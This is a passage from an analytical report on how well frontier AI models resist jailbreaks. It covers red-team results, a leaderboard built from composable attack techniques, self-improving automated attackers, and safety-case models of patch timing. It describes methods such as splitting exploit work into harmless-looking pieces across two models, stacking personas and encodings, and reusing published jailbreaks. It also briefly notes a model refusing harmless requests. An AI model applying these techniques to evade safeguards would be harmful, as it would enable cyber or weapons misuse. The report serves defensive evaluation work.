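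Shutting off the model for nearly three weeks was an overreaction, judging by the answers in Amazon's report. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. In the officials' defence, they had at most three days after the release to work out the extent of a bypass in a model that, without its safeguards, outperforms all but the most skilled human hackers. They may also have known something that the letter left out. A short suspension would have been easier to defend than one that lasted until Anthropic had built a new classifier.

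Anthropic later decided to allow much of what Amazon's researchers had extracted. Since September, all users have been able to use its newer model, Fable 5.1, to look for vulnerabilities in source code, though not in compiled programs, where attackers benefit more. The decision supports the view that the original behaviour was not very dangerous. It also reflects what other models could do by then, since a capability adds less risk once it is widely available.

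### The repaired safeguards

The figure of more than 99 percent applies to one known technique. If each try had an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who kept repeating the technique would have an even chance of getting through within 69 tries. Anthropic expects that any answers that get through would not be detailed enough to help. It is less clear how well the classifier resists someone who changes the technique, and the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked did badly against such changes. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

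The repair took up to 18 days, from the order to the announcement of the model's return. No one could exploit the flaw in the meantime because the model was switched off, an advantage developers rarely have. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Users had already been complaining about such refusals. In SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, IBM's head of offensive security research said Fable rejected even a request to read a blog post.

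The safeguards kept changing after July. Anthropic invited outside researchers to report hacking jailbreaks through HackerOne, and in August it revised the biology classifiers, partly so that more researchers could use the model for legitimate work. Any record of how long Fable 5 resisted attack therefore covers a series of systems, most of which differ from the one that AISI and the bounty hunters tested.

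Anthropic states in its 1 September system card for Fable 5.1 that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. This claim is weaker than the one it made in June, because a critical jailbreak must be easy to obtain and use as well as universal. On Anthropic's July draft scale, a technique scores zero for ease of discovery if a trusted reporter keeps it secret. A universal jailbreak known to only a few people could therefore exist without contradicting the September statement.

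The most informative test of Fable 5.1 came from Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable alone. But in ten sessions its testers split the task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and in four of those they produced a working exploit by also using a weaker model. In three of the four, the weaker model assembled the exploit from material Fable had written. In the fourth, Fable wrote and combined some components in separate conversations, and the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target.

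Each piece of these attacks was harmless enough to pass, and only the combination was dangerous, which is the structure that matters for pooling. A test limited to one conversation with one model would miss them. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided. If so, Fable added little, but the company presents this as an expectation, not a measurement. Giving the weaker model the same tasks and another 74 hours of human help would show whether the expectation is correct.

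Attacks without this kind of patient human work did worse. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attack program called Shade, which it had trained partly on techniques from its public contests. Shade got useful information on two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. This is evidence that a crowd's existing techniques, at least when automated this way, do not easily defeat the newest safeguards.

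### Automated attacks on three Claude models

The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) ran the largest independent study of these models. The first version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, appeared in June 2026. The revised version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, adds Fable 5.1 and replaces the three AI judges with five, at least four of which must rate an answer harmful. One of the original judges had rated nearly every apparent success harmful, so an answer needed only one more vote to count.

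In the study, all three models received the same harmful requests through two methods. In adaptive search, an attacking model tried several wordings, kept the promising ones and revised them for up to three rounds. In one-shot persuasion, the attacking model rewrote the request once with a persuasive pretext and never received the target's response.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
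| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both methods, hacking requests only | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Attempts that got any answer | 91% | 56% | 76% |
| Adaptive search, counting only attempts that got an answer | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

The results on hacking agree with Anthropic's tests. The additional classifiers on the Fable models cover hacking, biology and chemistry, among other things, and in the study no request for exploit development succeeded on either model with these two methods. On Opus 4.8, 22 percent of such requests succeeded. Fable 5 was weakest on misinformation, where 22 percent of attempts succeeded, so a single success rate for the whole model would hide the difference between hacking and misinformation.

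The study attributes most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 in adaptive search to Fable 5 often giving no answer. That is useful for understanding the underlying model, but it understates the safeguard's value, because an attacker who gets no answer has failed whether the model refused or a classifier intervened.

Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 overall, so a newer model is not necessarily harder to jailbreak. The size of the decline is uncertain because the researchers attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer attacking model and did not rerun the Fable 5 tests with it. Fable 5 was the most resistant under every judging rule, but Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 when an answer needed only one or two votes to count as harmful.

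The researchers made about 47,000 attempts on each of the two earlier models with old disguises such as ciphers and role-play templates, and at most 0.2 percent succeeded. A community that only shared such templates would get very little from these models. In adaptive search, which used three rounds of automated rewording, about half of the successes came in the first round. This is weak evidence that persistence adds little, because three automated rounds are a poor guide to a campaign in which people spend months learning how a safeguard behaves.

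Results for OpenAI's models also suggest that resistance can look worse once attackers have had time to work on a model. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that in June OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as having its "most robust safety stack to date". In the test OpenAI published with Astra in September, Sol's trained refusals alone stopped only 59 percent of the hacking jailbreaks.

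### What AISI's timings can show

AISI's record of how long experts take to break safeguards is unusual because one organisation has attacked successive models. Its testers presumably brought their methods and experience from one model to the next. If so, the fortyfold rise between two models in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse is more impressive than it would be if the testers had been new to the task.

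Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Fable 5 cannot serve as a third data point. AISI warned that the time it spent on Fable does not measure the model's relative robustness and is not comparable with its other tests. The testing window was short, and the team had to adapt its methods to long tasks in which the model uses tools. The Fable tests also concerned hacking rather than biology.

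The Fable result shows a problem with timing the first break. An evaluator who recorded only AISI's first success would conclude that an expert can break Fable in an afternoon, but the safeguard would appear to have held if the evaluator counted only reliable, complete attacks. The time to a first break is useful only if the evaluator also reports what the attacker could do by then.

### Jailbreaks that stay secret

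Public reports cannot establish how often attackers succeed, because they miss anyone who keeps a working jailbreak secret. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to look for such cases. After Pliny's claim, it reviewed recent use and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. This is somewhat reassuring, but a review may miss the same attacks as the classifiers it is checking. If four attacks had succeeded and the review had an independent 50 percent chance of catching each one, it would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time.

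Fable 5 was on sale for about 65 days before the September system card. Suppose no one found a universal jailbreak in that time, and any discovery would have become public. By the rule of three, the true rate of discovery could still be as high as one every three weeks. Two months of data on one model cannot rule out the slow, cumulative attacks that session tests are most likely to miss.

Secrecy about methods is a separate obstacle. Anthropic and AISI describe what their testers achieved but not the prompts they used. This is sensible, since a full description would help attackers, but it means outsiders can't tell whether Amazon's researchers, Pliny and AISI found related weaknesses or whether any of them built on another's work.

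Trajectory Labs' work is the clearest example of attackers building on earlier techniques. It developed its Firefox attack on an earlier version of Fable's safeguards, then needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It spent about five more days applying Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method already published by other researchers, and got answers to some single questions but no universal jailbreak. Both efforts reused earlier discoveries, but skilled people needed days to apply them, much longer than it takes to copy a prompt from a forum.

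## Evaluations that pool and recombine known techniques

Evaluators can reuse earlier discoveries more systematically than Trajectory Labs did by collecting the techniques that attackers already share and testing them in new combinations. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, built its AI Security Leaderboard this way in July 2026. The leaderboard measures how well a model withstands the techniques a community already knows, but not what the community might learn by attacking that model for months.

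### How the leaderboard builds and tests jailbreaks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) breaks jailbreaks down into 67 "primitives", single techniques that people can combine. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request. Another 21 strengthen it, for example by giving the model a persona, and 17 change its form, for example by encoding it. The remaining 6 are follow-up messages for after the first answer.

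Most of the primitives came from papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers. The team usually rewrote them, because developers tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate widely. But some developers don't patch even those. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Replaying old jailbreaks takes almost no effort, so developers have little excuse for not doing it before they release a new version.

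A small number of techniques can be combined into a huge number of jailbreaks. An attacker can include or leave out each of the 21 strengthening techniques, which gives 2^21, or about two million, versions of each core strategy. With 23 core strategies, that makes about 48 million jailbreaks. Changing the request's form or adding a follow-up raises the total to more than 100 million, even after excluding combinations that make no sense and keeping to the team's limit of one change of form per jailbreak.

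Timm and colleagues tested two samples of these combinations, which they call variants. They drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. Both samples covered the core strategies evenly. They put each variant through up to three rounds on each model and separated the results for chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and hacking requests.

| Round | Requests per domain | Share that must succeed |
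|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

A variant that passed the last round counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. Round 1 took 60,000 attempts per model, whereas trying every variant on every request would have taken 540,000. Round 1 rejects few good jailbreaks, since a variant that works on three-quarters of requests has a 97 percent chance of passing, compared with 6 percent for one that works on a fifth.

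Automated judges decided which attempts had succeeded. The team checked 600 answers by hand and found that the judges had counted 2.3 percent of failures as successes and missed 23.6 percent of successes. In biology, they missed a third of successes. If those errors were random, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67 percent and usually fail the last round. The absence of universal biology jailbreaks is therefore weaker evidence than the hacking results, where the judges missed 11 percent of successes.

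### What one expert's experience added

The table counts variants that were universal in at least one domain.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal among 1,000 random variants | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Rate | 6.3% | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Universal among the expert's 500 | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Rate | 77% | 46% | 0% | 0% |

Per variant, the expert did 12 times as well as random search against Grok and 26 times as well against Gemini. Both samples used the same 67 parts, so the difference comes from one person's knowledge of which parts work and how to combine them. This is good evidence that accumulated know-how helps attackers beyond access to the techniques. It also implies that a test by newcomers with a list of known tricks could greatly underestimate how often experienced attackers succeed against a weak model.

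The practical effect on such a model is smaller than the ratio suggests, because a patient attacker with no experience would have succeeded anyway. Experience reduced the average number of variants needed for a success from about 16 to just over one for Grok, and from about 56 to about two for Gemini.

The same experience had no measurable effect against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The expert chose one set of variants for all the models and could not revise it after seeing how each model responded. These two models therefore resisted what the expert already knew, but they might not resist the same expert after a month of practice on them.

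Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on existing weak points more effective but did not reveal new ones. They cite a correlation of 0.93 between the expert's success rates and those of random search across ten combinations of model and domain. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because both methods would do best in the least protected domains even if they exploited different flaws there. The expert's failure to break either strong model is better evidence.

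A test that finds no universal jailbreaks can also miss many. By the rule of three, zero successes among 1,000 random variants is consistent with a success rate of up to 0.3 percent, or 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.5 either, although AISI's testers had found one for the model's hacking safeguards. OpenAI may have fixed the flaw in the meantime, or the jailbreak may use a technique outside the 67 primitives.

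The leaderboard leaves out adaptive attacks. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models, but running them on so many variants would have cost too much. Including them might not have changed the result for Fable 5, since Trajectory Labs had already tried one of the excluded methods without getting a universal jailbreak.

### What the dollar figures mean

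FAR.AI publishes two kinds of cost. The simpler one divides the money it spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other estimates what an attacker who wants just one reliable jailbreak would spend. This attacker tries variants in random order, screens each on 8 requests, and tests the promising ones on 103 in total to be confident that they work at least three-quarters of the time. The expected cost is

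*c* × (8 + 95*s*) × (*n*/*W*) × *R*.

Here *c* is the average price of an attempt, *s* is the share of variants that pass the screen, *n* is the number of variants, and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests. *R* corrects for successful variants that closely resemble one another.

Suppose one variant in ten passes the screen and one in 16 is universal. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per variant on average and needs 16 variants, so a jailbreak takes about 280 attempts, compared with about 1,650 without the screen. FAR.AI estimates a similar reduction for Grok, with the median cost per domain falling from $925 to $164.

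The correction *R* is close to ten if ten successful variants are near-copies of one idea, and equals one if they have nothing in common. It is debatable because an attacker who picks variants at random has the same chance of hitting one of the ten either way. Similarity matters more to the developer, who might stop ten similar variants with a single fix.

If no variant succeeds, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so FAR.AI sets *W* to 3, following the rule of three, and reports a lower bound of $14,200. Testing twice as many variants without a success would double this bound, even if the model stayed the same. The bound is the same for Fable 5, for GPT-5.6 Sol and for Grok 4.5 on biology, so it can't show which of them is stronger. It is also a lower bound on the average cost, not the minimum. If the average were exactly $14,200, an attacker would still have a 39 percent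 chance of succeeding for half that amount.

The estimated cost of a jailbreak depends heavily on the measure used. Jailbreaking Grok for hacking costs $24 according to FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), but $206 under the attacker model. The post also states that a $58 attack extracted harmful information in every domain, but the technical report lists no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5. Both measures count only payments for using the model, not the work of building the toolkit, the expert's time or the cost of replacing banned accounts. The ranking of the models is much more reliable than the prices, since it stayed the same under every set of assumptions Timm and colleagues tried.

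FAR.AI also uses the tests to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered combination of these techniques can reliably get operational help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. FAR.AI considers the standard achievable because other companies already use the necessary defences, and suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. The standard is a sensible minimum, but it will need frequent revision as attackers develop new techniques.

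To limit leaks, FAR.AI removed operational details from the public report and gave the companies an unredacted version before publication. Government bodies and established researchers can request a copy. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses a private library of attacks drawn from 19 public contests, and keeps the test items secret so that they stay out of training data. In November 2026 it put the chance that a single attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. New contests can add attacks, so a library like this captures some of what a crowd learns over time.

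### Automated attackers with growing libraries

An attacking program can add to its own library of strategies as it runs. *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (2025) describes how an earlier program, AutoDAN-Turbo, does this. One language model writes jailbreaks, another scores the target's answers, and a third identifies the strategy behind each success and stores it. The program files each strategy under the refusal it overcame, so it can look the strategy up when a target refuses in a similar way.

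It is unclear how much AutoDAN-Turbo learns. *PLAGUE* (2025) reports that only the strategies people supplied at the start clearly improved AutoDAN-Turbo's results. If so, its strategy library mostly preserves human knowledge.

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learns from published research. One agent searches recent papers for attacks, writes code for the promising ones, and normally adds them to a library only if they succeed at least 30 percent of the time on a small test. Another agent chooses combinations using a record of past results. The program succeeded 28 percent of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, twice the rate of the best alternative, though AutoDAN-Turbo did better against GPT-4o. Developers have long since replaced both models, but the approach is still an inexpensive way to keep a red team up to date with public techniques, and criminals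 seem to get most of their techniques from public sources.

In *AutoRISE* (2026), Microsoft researchers Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri tested more directly what a growing library contributes. They gave an AI agent nine known techniques and 30 rounds to improve its attacks on GPT-4.1, and compared three sets of rules for what the agent could change.

| What the agent could change | Success rate in rounds 18 to 30 |
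|---|---|
| Only settings, such as how often to use each technique | 46% |
| Settings, and new techniques for the library | 64% |
| The whole attack program | 79% |

Adding techniques clearly helped, but each addition produced only a round or two of new kinds of attack before the prompts became repetitive. The agent did better when it could also change how it chose and combined techniques. The comparison used a single, fairly weak target model, so the gains may be larger or smaller on other models.

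The agent's results on stronger models are more direct evidence of what the leaderboard misses. The nine starting techniques succeeded only 1 or 2 percent of the time against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. The agent added two more over 150 rounds, and these two produced 97 percent of its successes. Its best prompts worked 12 percent of the time on GPT-5.4 and 27 percent on o4-mini. A test limited to the starting techniques would have made both models look much safer. However, the requests ranged from hate speech to weapons, and the agent did not have to find a universal jailbreak, so these results are weak evidence about the safeguards on Fable 5.

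Two such runs, one against ordinary models and one against these stronger ones, cost $116 and took about 15 hours. At that price, a developer could repeat the exercise for every release. Gautam and colleagues told the affected companies about their findings before publication and plan to release the prompts under a licence for safety research. But their paper also prints some of the most successful prompts, which undermines the licence.

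Programs that learn from past successes can credit the wrong tool. If an attacker usually tries the same tool first, that tool will appear in many successful records even when a later tool caused the success. In *RedEvoAgent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore credit only the tool used immediately before a success. Their program condenses its records into a short written guide and keeps a revision to the guide only if it improves results on a separate set of requests. Human teams could apply the same rule to their own notes.

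Learning to attack one model can also help against another. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), a program that had learned which techniques to combine against Llama 3 succeeded 55.5 percent of the time on Mistral without further training, compared with 25.2 percent for random combinations. Evaluators could therefore practise on cheap, downloadable models before attacking an expensive one, as real attackers can.

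### Passing findings to other testers

Human red teams rarely work long enough to build up much shared knowledge. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, and the reported time limits generally ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. A shared notebook could carry knowledge from one short exercise to the next. Testers would record every attempt there, including near-misses, and the next round would start from an edited summary.

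AI attackers already build on what they learned from earlier attempts. The AutoRISE agent kept notes on why each change had helped or failed, but it did so under all three sets of rules, so the experiment can't show how much the notes contributed. OpenAI has built a system that lets an attacker carry lessons from one task to the next. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested the system on ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained for red-teaming, made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. Both could carry lessons forward, so the difference shows that attackers also need the skill to use what they have learned.

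Another OpenAI experiment measured how much an attacker gains by building on earlier attempts. An attacking model made the same number of attempts either independently or in sequence, with the results of earlier attempts visible only in the sequential case. It succeeded more often in sequence, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts. This supports the earlier calculation that many short, separate sessions can miss what a longer search would find. But the attacking model received much more feedback than an outsider would, including scores from judges and often the probabilities the target assigned to its words.

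A shared notebook for human testers need not cost much. At $100 an hour, 20 people working 50 hours each cost $100,000, and an editor for the notebook might add a few thousand dollars. Developers would also need to keep better records. Cunningham and colleagues describe recent Anthropic tests in which participants report how long each jailbreak took to develop. In a pooled test, that figure would be misleading unless testers also recorded which earlier findings they had used.

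Developers could also give a known jailbreak to people who have not worked on the model before. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that its safeguards are adequate, contains the closest published design. When a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer creates several variations and gives them to other red team members. The developer continues its normal patching, every 24 hours or sooner if a tester gets a set number of harmful answers. The exercise measures how much a group can extract using a known jailbreak before the patch works.

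The proposal describes a hypothetical developer and has no results. It also starts from a complete jailbreak, so it would test reuse and patching but not whether strangers can finish one another's partial work. A developer could test for this by recruiting two groups of new testers and giving only one group a notebook of attacks that almost worked. With 20 people in each group working 20 hours each, the testers' time would cost about $80,000 at the same hourly rate.

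Seeing earlier findings might narrow testers' ideas, as knowledge of existing jailbreaks may have done in Yu and colleagues' study. But Feffer and colleagues found that AI attackers succeeded more often when their instructions included examples. Those instructions were based on only five real templates and also differed in other ways, so the examples may not have caused the improvement. Keeping the notebook from some testers would guard against everyone pursuing the same ideas.

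Sharing findings increases the risk of leaks. If each of 20 testers has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking a jailbreak, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one does. Testing on a harmless stand-in topic would reduce the damage from a leak, though a technique that works on that topic may also work on dangerous requests. Giving each tester a different variation would help trace a leak, and the developer could wait until it had a fix to share a complete jailbreak widely.

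### Attacking each repaired version

A community keeps attacking after a patch, so a realistic test should too. In the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, attacking and defending teams met in successive tournaments and could improve their systems between them. *RedTWIZ* (2025), by one of the attacking teams, reports that the team's score on one measure fell from 10.8 to 7.8 percent, partly because the defenders had become more resistant. *ASTRA* (2025), by another team, reports that after a redesign its success rate against one defender rose from 22 percent to more than 90 percent between tournaments. This was the team's largest improvement, but it shows that a single round can be misleading, since the defender had looked strong until the attackers changed their method.

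Attackers can still benefit from past successes after a defender is updated. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) followed automated attackers over 24 rounds. In the later rounds of an experiment that trained attacker and defender together, attacks resembling a previous success succeeded 12 percentage points more often than other attacks while the defender stayed the same, and 11 points more often immediately after a defender update. These updates evidently did little to make the attackers' experience less useful, though a patch aimed at a specific jailbreak might do more.

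New attacks also stayed close to ones that had already worked, much as the fully connected groups in the remedy game settled on one path. Wallace and colleagues saw similar narrowing when they trained an attacker against a single defender, but training it against several different defenders encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses. A red team that practises on several models might stay more inventive for the same reason.

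GPT-Red is the largest test of this kind. OpenAI trained it against defenders that were learning to resist it, with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for a comparable stage of training its main models. When one kind of attack stopped working, GPT-Red switched to others, and later versions were generally better than earlier ones against every defender. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a repeat of Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded against the new model less than 4 percent of the time.

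That is a considerable achievement, but GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same program that tested it, so an attacker who uses different methods might do better. The work mostly concerns prompt injection rather than requests for help with weapons, and few outside evaluators could afford to do the same.

Developers can pool fixes as well as attacks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes programs that take turns cheating on a test of AI agents and fixing the flaw that allowed it. The fixes go into a common store so that a fix for one task also protects others. The paper applies this method to benchmarks, but AI companies could use the same idea for safeguards, to stop a jailbreak patched by one company from working on another company's model.

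FAR.AI could add some learning to its leaderboard without a huge training run. It could show its expert the results of round 1, including variants that worked on only one or two of the eight requests, and ask for 500 more. For comparison, an equally skilled person who had not seen the results could write another 500. Screening both sets would take 40,000 attempts per model. If the informed expert broke Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and the uninformed one did not, that would be evidence that attackers need feedback as well as a stock of known techniques to defeat the strongest safeguards.

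## Continuous testing, patching and risk estimates during deployment

A developer that keeps attacking its own model after release will notice when a safeguard becomes easier to evade. It then has to decide whether the change is dangerous enough to justify restricting the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes a way to decide. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. This one uses the time testers spend attacking the safeguards to estimate yearly harm, and the developer keeps updating the estimate while the model is in use.

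### From testers' hours to yearly harm

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent one route to large-scale harm. Testers try to get the safeguarded model to answer them, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). The developer then plots an evasion-cost curve for each tester, which shows the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards.

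The developer tests account bans separately, because constant bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. Testers keep their accounts but learn when they would have been banned, and the developer adds time to their totals for each ban. Another team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. The developer then combines the curves and extends them to larger numbers of requests.

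The uplift model joins this result to experts' estimates of how attackers behave.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts a year |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt |
| T | Time an attacker invests in an attempt, with probability density f_T(t) |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no AI assistant |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards |
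| p_post(t) | The same chance with the safeguarded assistant |
| r | Number of requests the attacker has completed |
| Q | Requests an attacker completes per unit of time without safeguards |
| E(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to complete r requests, which varies between people |

The expected damage in a year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt,

where the integral covers every length of time an attacker might invest. Using p_none gives the risk without the assistant, and using p_post gives the risk with the safeguarded one. The difference between them is the uplift. Experts can estimate p_none and p_pre, and the model derives p_post from the equation

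p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

In this risk model, safeguards don't change the chance of success after *r* requests, but they make those requests take longer. An attacker who makes five requests a day and needs 100 answers would take 20 days with an unprotected AI model. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the attacker needs 80 days for the same chance of success. Safeguards reduce risk because some attackers give up before they finish. If there are 120 attempts a year, and half of the attackers would persist for 20 days but only a tenth for 80, the safeguards cut the number who get all 100 answers from 60 a year to 12.

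The printed formula for the risk without AI mistakenly uses p_pre where the definitions call for p_none. Evading safeguards can only slow an attacker down, so p_post is never higher than p_pre at a given time. As printed, the formula would therefore never show a safeguarded model adding any risk.

Outsiders usually can't do this calculation for a real model. The calculation requires test results with and without safeguards, and *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) finds that companies rarely evaluate both versions of a model.

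### One jailbreak, many attackers

The uplift model treats attempts as independent, which seems to rule out any sharing between attackers. On its own, that assumption introduces little error into the estimate of average harm. If one shared jailbreak made ten attempts succeed in one year and no attempts succeeded in the next nine years, the average would still be one success a year.

The developer's method of estimating E(r) is the larger problem. The safety case requires testers to be more skilled, on average, than individual novices, whom it defines as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. But a novice who copies a jailbreak can evade safeguards faster than an expert who has to find one. In the example above, a public jailbreak that removed the 60-day delay would raise the number of attackers who get every answer from 12 back to 60, even if none of them became more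 skilled.

Clymer and colleagues anticipate this, so their testers keep working for months after release. The testers search the internet for jailbreaks and can buy them on the dark web using the resources a novice would have. The developer also buys jailbreaks if the black-market price falls below what a novice might pay. When a tester finds a working jailbreak on a forum, that tester needs much less effort to evade the safeguards, and the risk estimate rises.

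This is a good way to account for the reuse of finished jailbreaks, if testers can find them. It would miss a private group that pools unfinished work and never sells the result. Other rules may partly compensate for this gap because they favour the testers. Testers can attempt the requests in any order, starting with the easiest, and can see each answer's score and try again. A real attacker has to follow a project's steps in order and often cannot tell whether an answer is right.

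Copying a jailbreak may also leave an attacker with considerable work. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the four entrants who passed all eight levels of its public demonstration took 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. After passing seven levels, each still needed at least three more hours for the last question. If every question took three hours, an attacker with 50 questions would need 150 hours after learning the general method. The last question may have been unusually hard, and a better jailbreak might work on new questions without adjustment. A developer could measure the remaining work by timing newcomers who start with a known jailbreak, and use both their curve and the discoverers' curve in the uplift model.

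### When safeguards suddenly fail

Clymer and colleagues also simulate the worst case. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Attackers who are partway through keep their progress and continue as fast as they would without safeguards. With the example values, risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. The safety case allows the developer one month to correct a dangerous deployment by improving the safeguards or, if necessary, restricting access, so the developer would respond in time.

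The margin is smaller than it looks, because the three months start when the jailbreak appears but the developer's month starts only when the developer recognises the danger. That leaves about two months to notice it. Among the jailbreak families that Shen and colleagues traced, Discord users kept one off the websites for 109 days, although a developer might have found it sooner in its own logs.

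The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak does not change how many people attempt an attack. That seems optimistic for a well-publicised jailbreak. If the news doubled the number of attempts, the risk would eventually double too and would cross the threshold sooner.

The simulation is more cautious in assuming that a jailbroken model is as capable as an unprotected one, since many jailbreaks make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74 percent to 49 and 32 percent. In its 2025 report, Anthropic used such losses as part of its case that the safeguards were adequate.

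That argument has since weakened. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested jailbreaks on three later Claude models, using 25 harmful biology requests and Anthropic's latest deployed classifier. Boundary Point Jailbreaking evaded the classifier 92 to 100 percent of the time and reduced the models' capabilities by less than 5 percent. Trajectory Labs later tried the method on Fable 5 without getting a universal jailbreak, so newer safeguards may resist it better. But developers can no longer assume that a jailbreak that evades their classifiers will also substantially degrade the model's answers.

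Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, so the three-month delay is an illustration, not a forecast. The delay arises because the simulated attackers need sustained help. If someone could do great harm after a few days of access, a response that took a month would be far too slow. Clymer and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

### How long a jailbreak stays live

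The value of a fast patch depends on how much of an attacker's project the jailbreak covers. Suppose attackers make 120 attempts a year, spread evenly, and each lasts 30 days, so about ten are under way at any time. A new jailbreak helps the people behind those ten, as well as anyone who starts before the developer fixes it.

| Days until the fix | Attempts with some access | Attempts with access throughout | Average access, for those with any |
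|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 23 | 3 | 17 days |
| 10 | 13 | 0 | 7.5 days |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 day |

If an attempt takes 30 days, a jailbreak that works for 40 days is available during at least part of any attempt that starts within a 70-day period. It is available for the whole attempt only if the attempt starts in the jailbreak's first ten days. If the jailbreak is fixed in 10 days instead of 40, no attacker has it throughout, but the number who get some help falls by less than half.

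Whether fixing a jailbreak in ten days is good enough depends on how long attackers need access. If an attack requires advice on all 30 days, the ten-day fix defeats every attempt. If a week of access is enough, a jailbreak that lasts ten days still supports about nine attempts, compared with 18 for one that lasts 40 days. A fix within a day would stop all of these attempts.

In its 2025 report, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. At that rate, an attacker with a 30-day project would have three to six days of access on average. Anthropic assumes that a would-be weapon maker needs answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, but someone who knew the questions in advance could save them and ask them all in three days.

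Attackers whose next question depends on the result of an experiment could not do that. But if a jailbreak worked for one day in every ten, at regular intervals, they would wait only about four days on average for the next one. At that rate, public jailbreaks would slow a patient attacker but not necessarily stop the project.

The forecast also leaves out private jailbreaks. Anthropic considers these less of a threat because an attacker would have to find one well before "the collective ecosystem" of bounty hunters, red-teamers and people who post jailbreaks publicly. On this view, these groups help protect the model because the developer can fix the jailbreaks they reveal.

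The rediscovery rates for software flaws only partly support this argument. They suggest that a crowd would probably expose an ordinary hobbyist's jailbreak but could take years to find one that a skilled private group kept secret.

### How fast defenders learn

Developers can also use shared jailbreaks to keep their detectors up to date. *JailbreaksOverTime* trained a detector on the first month of a dataset of 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 ordinary ones, dated from February to December 2023. The detector was not updated after that, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent over the next nine months.

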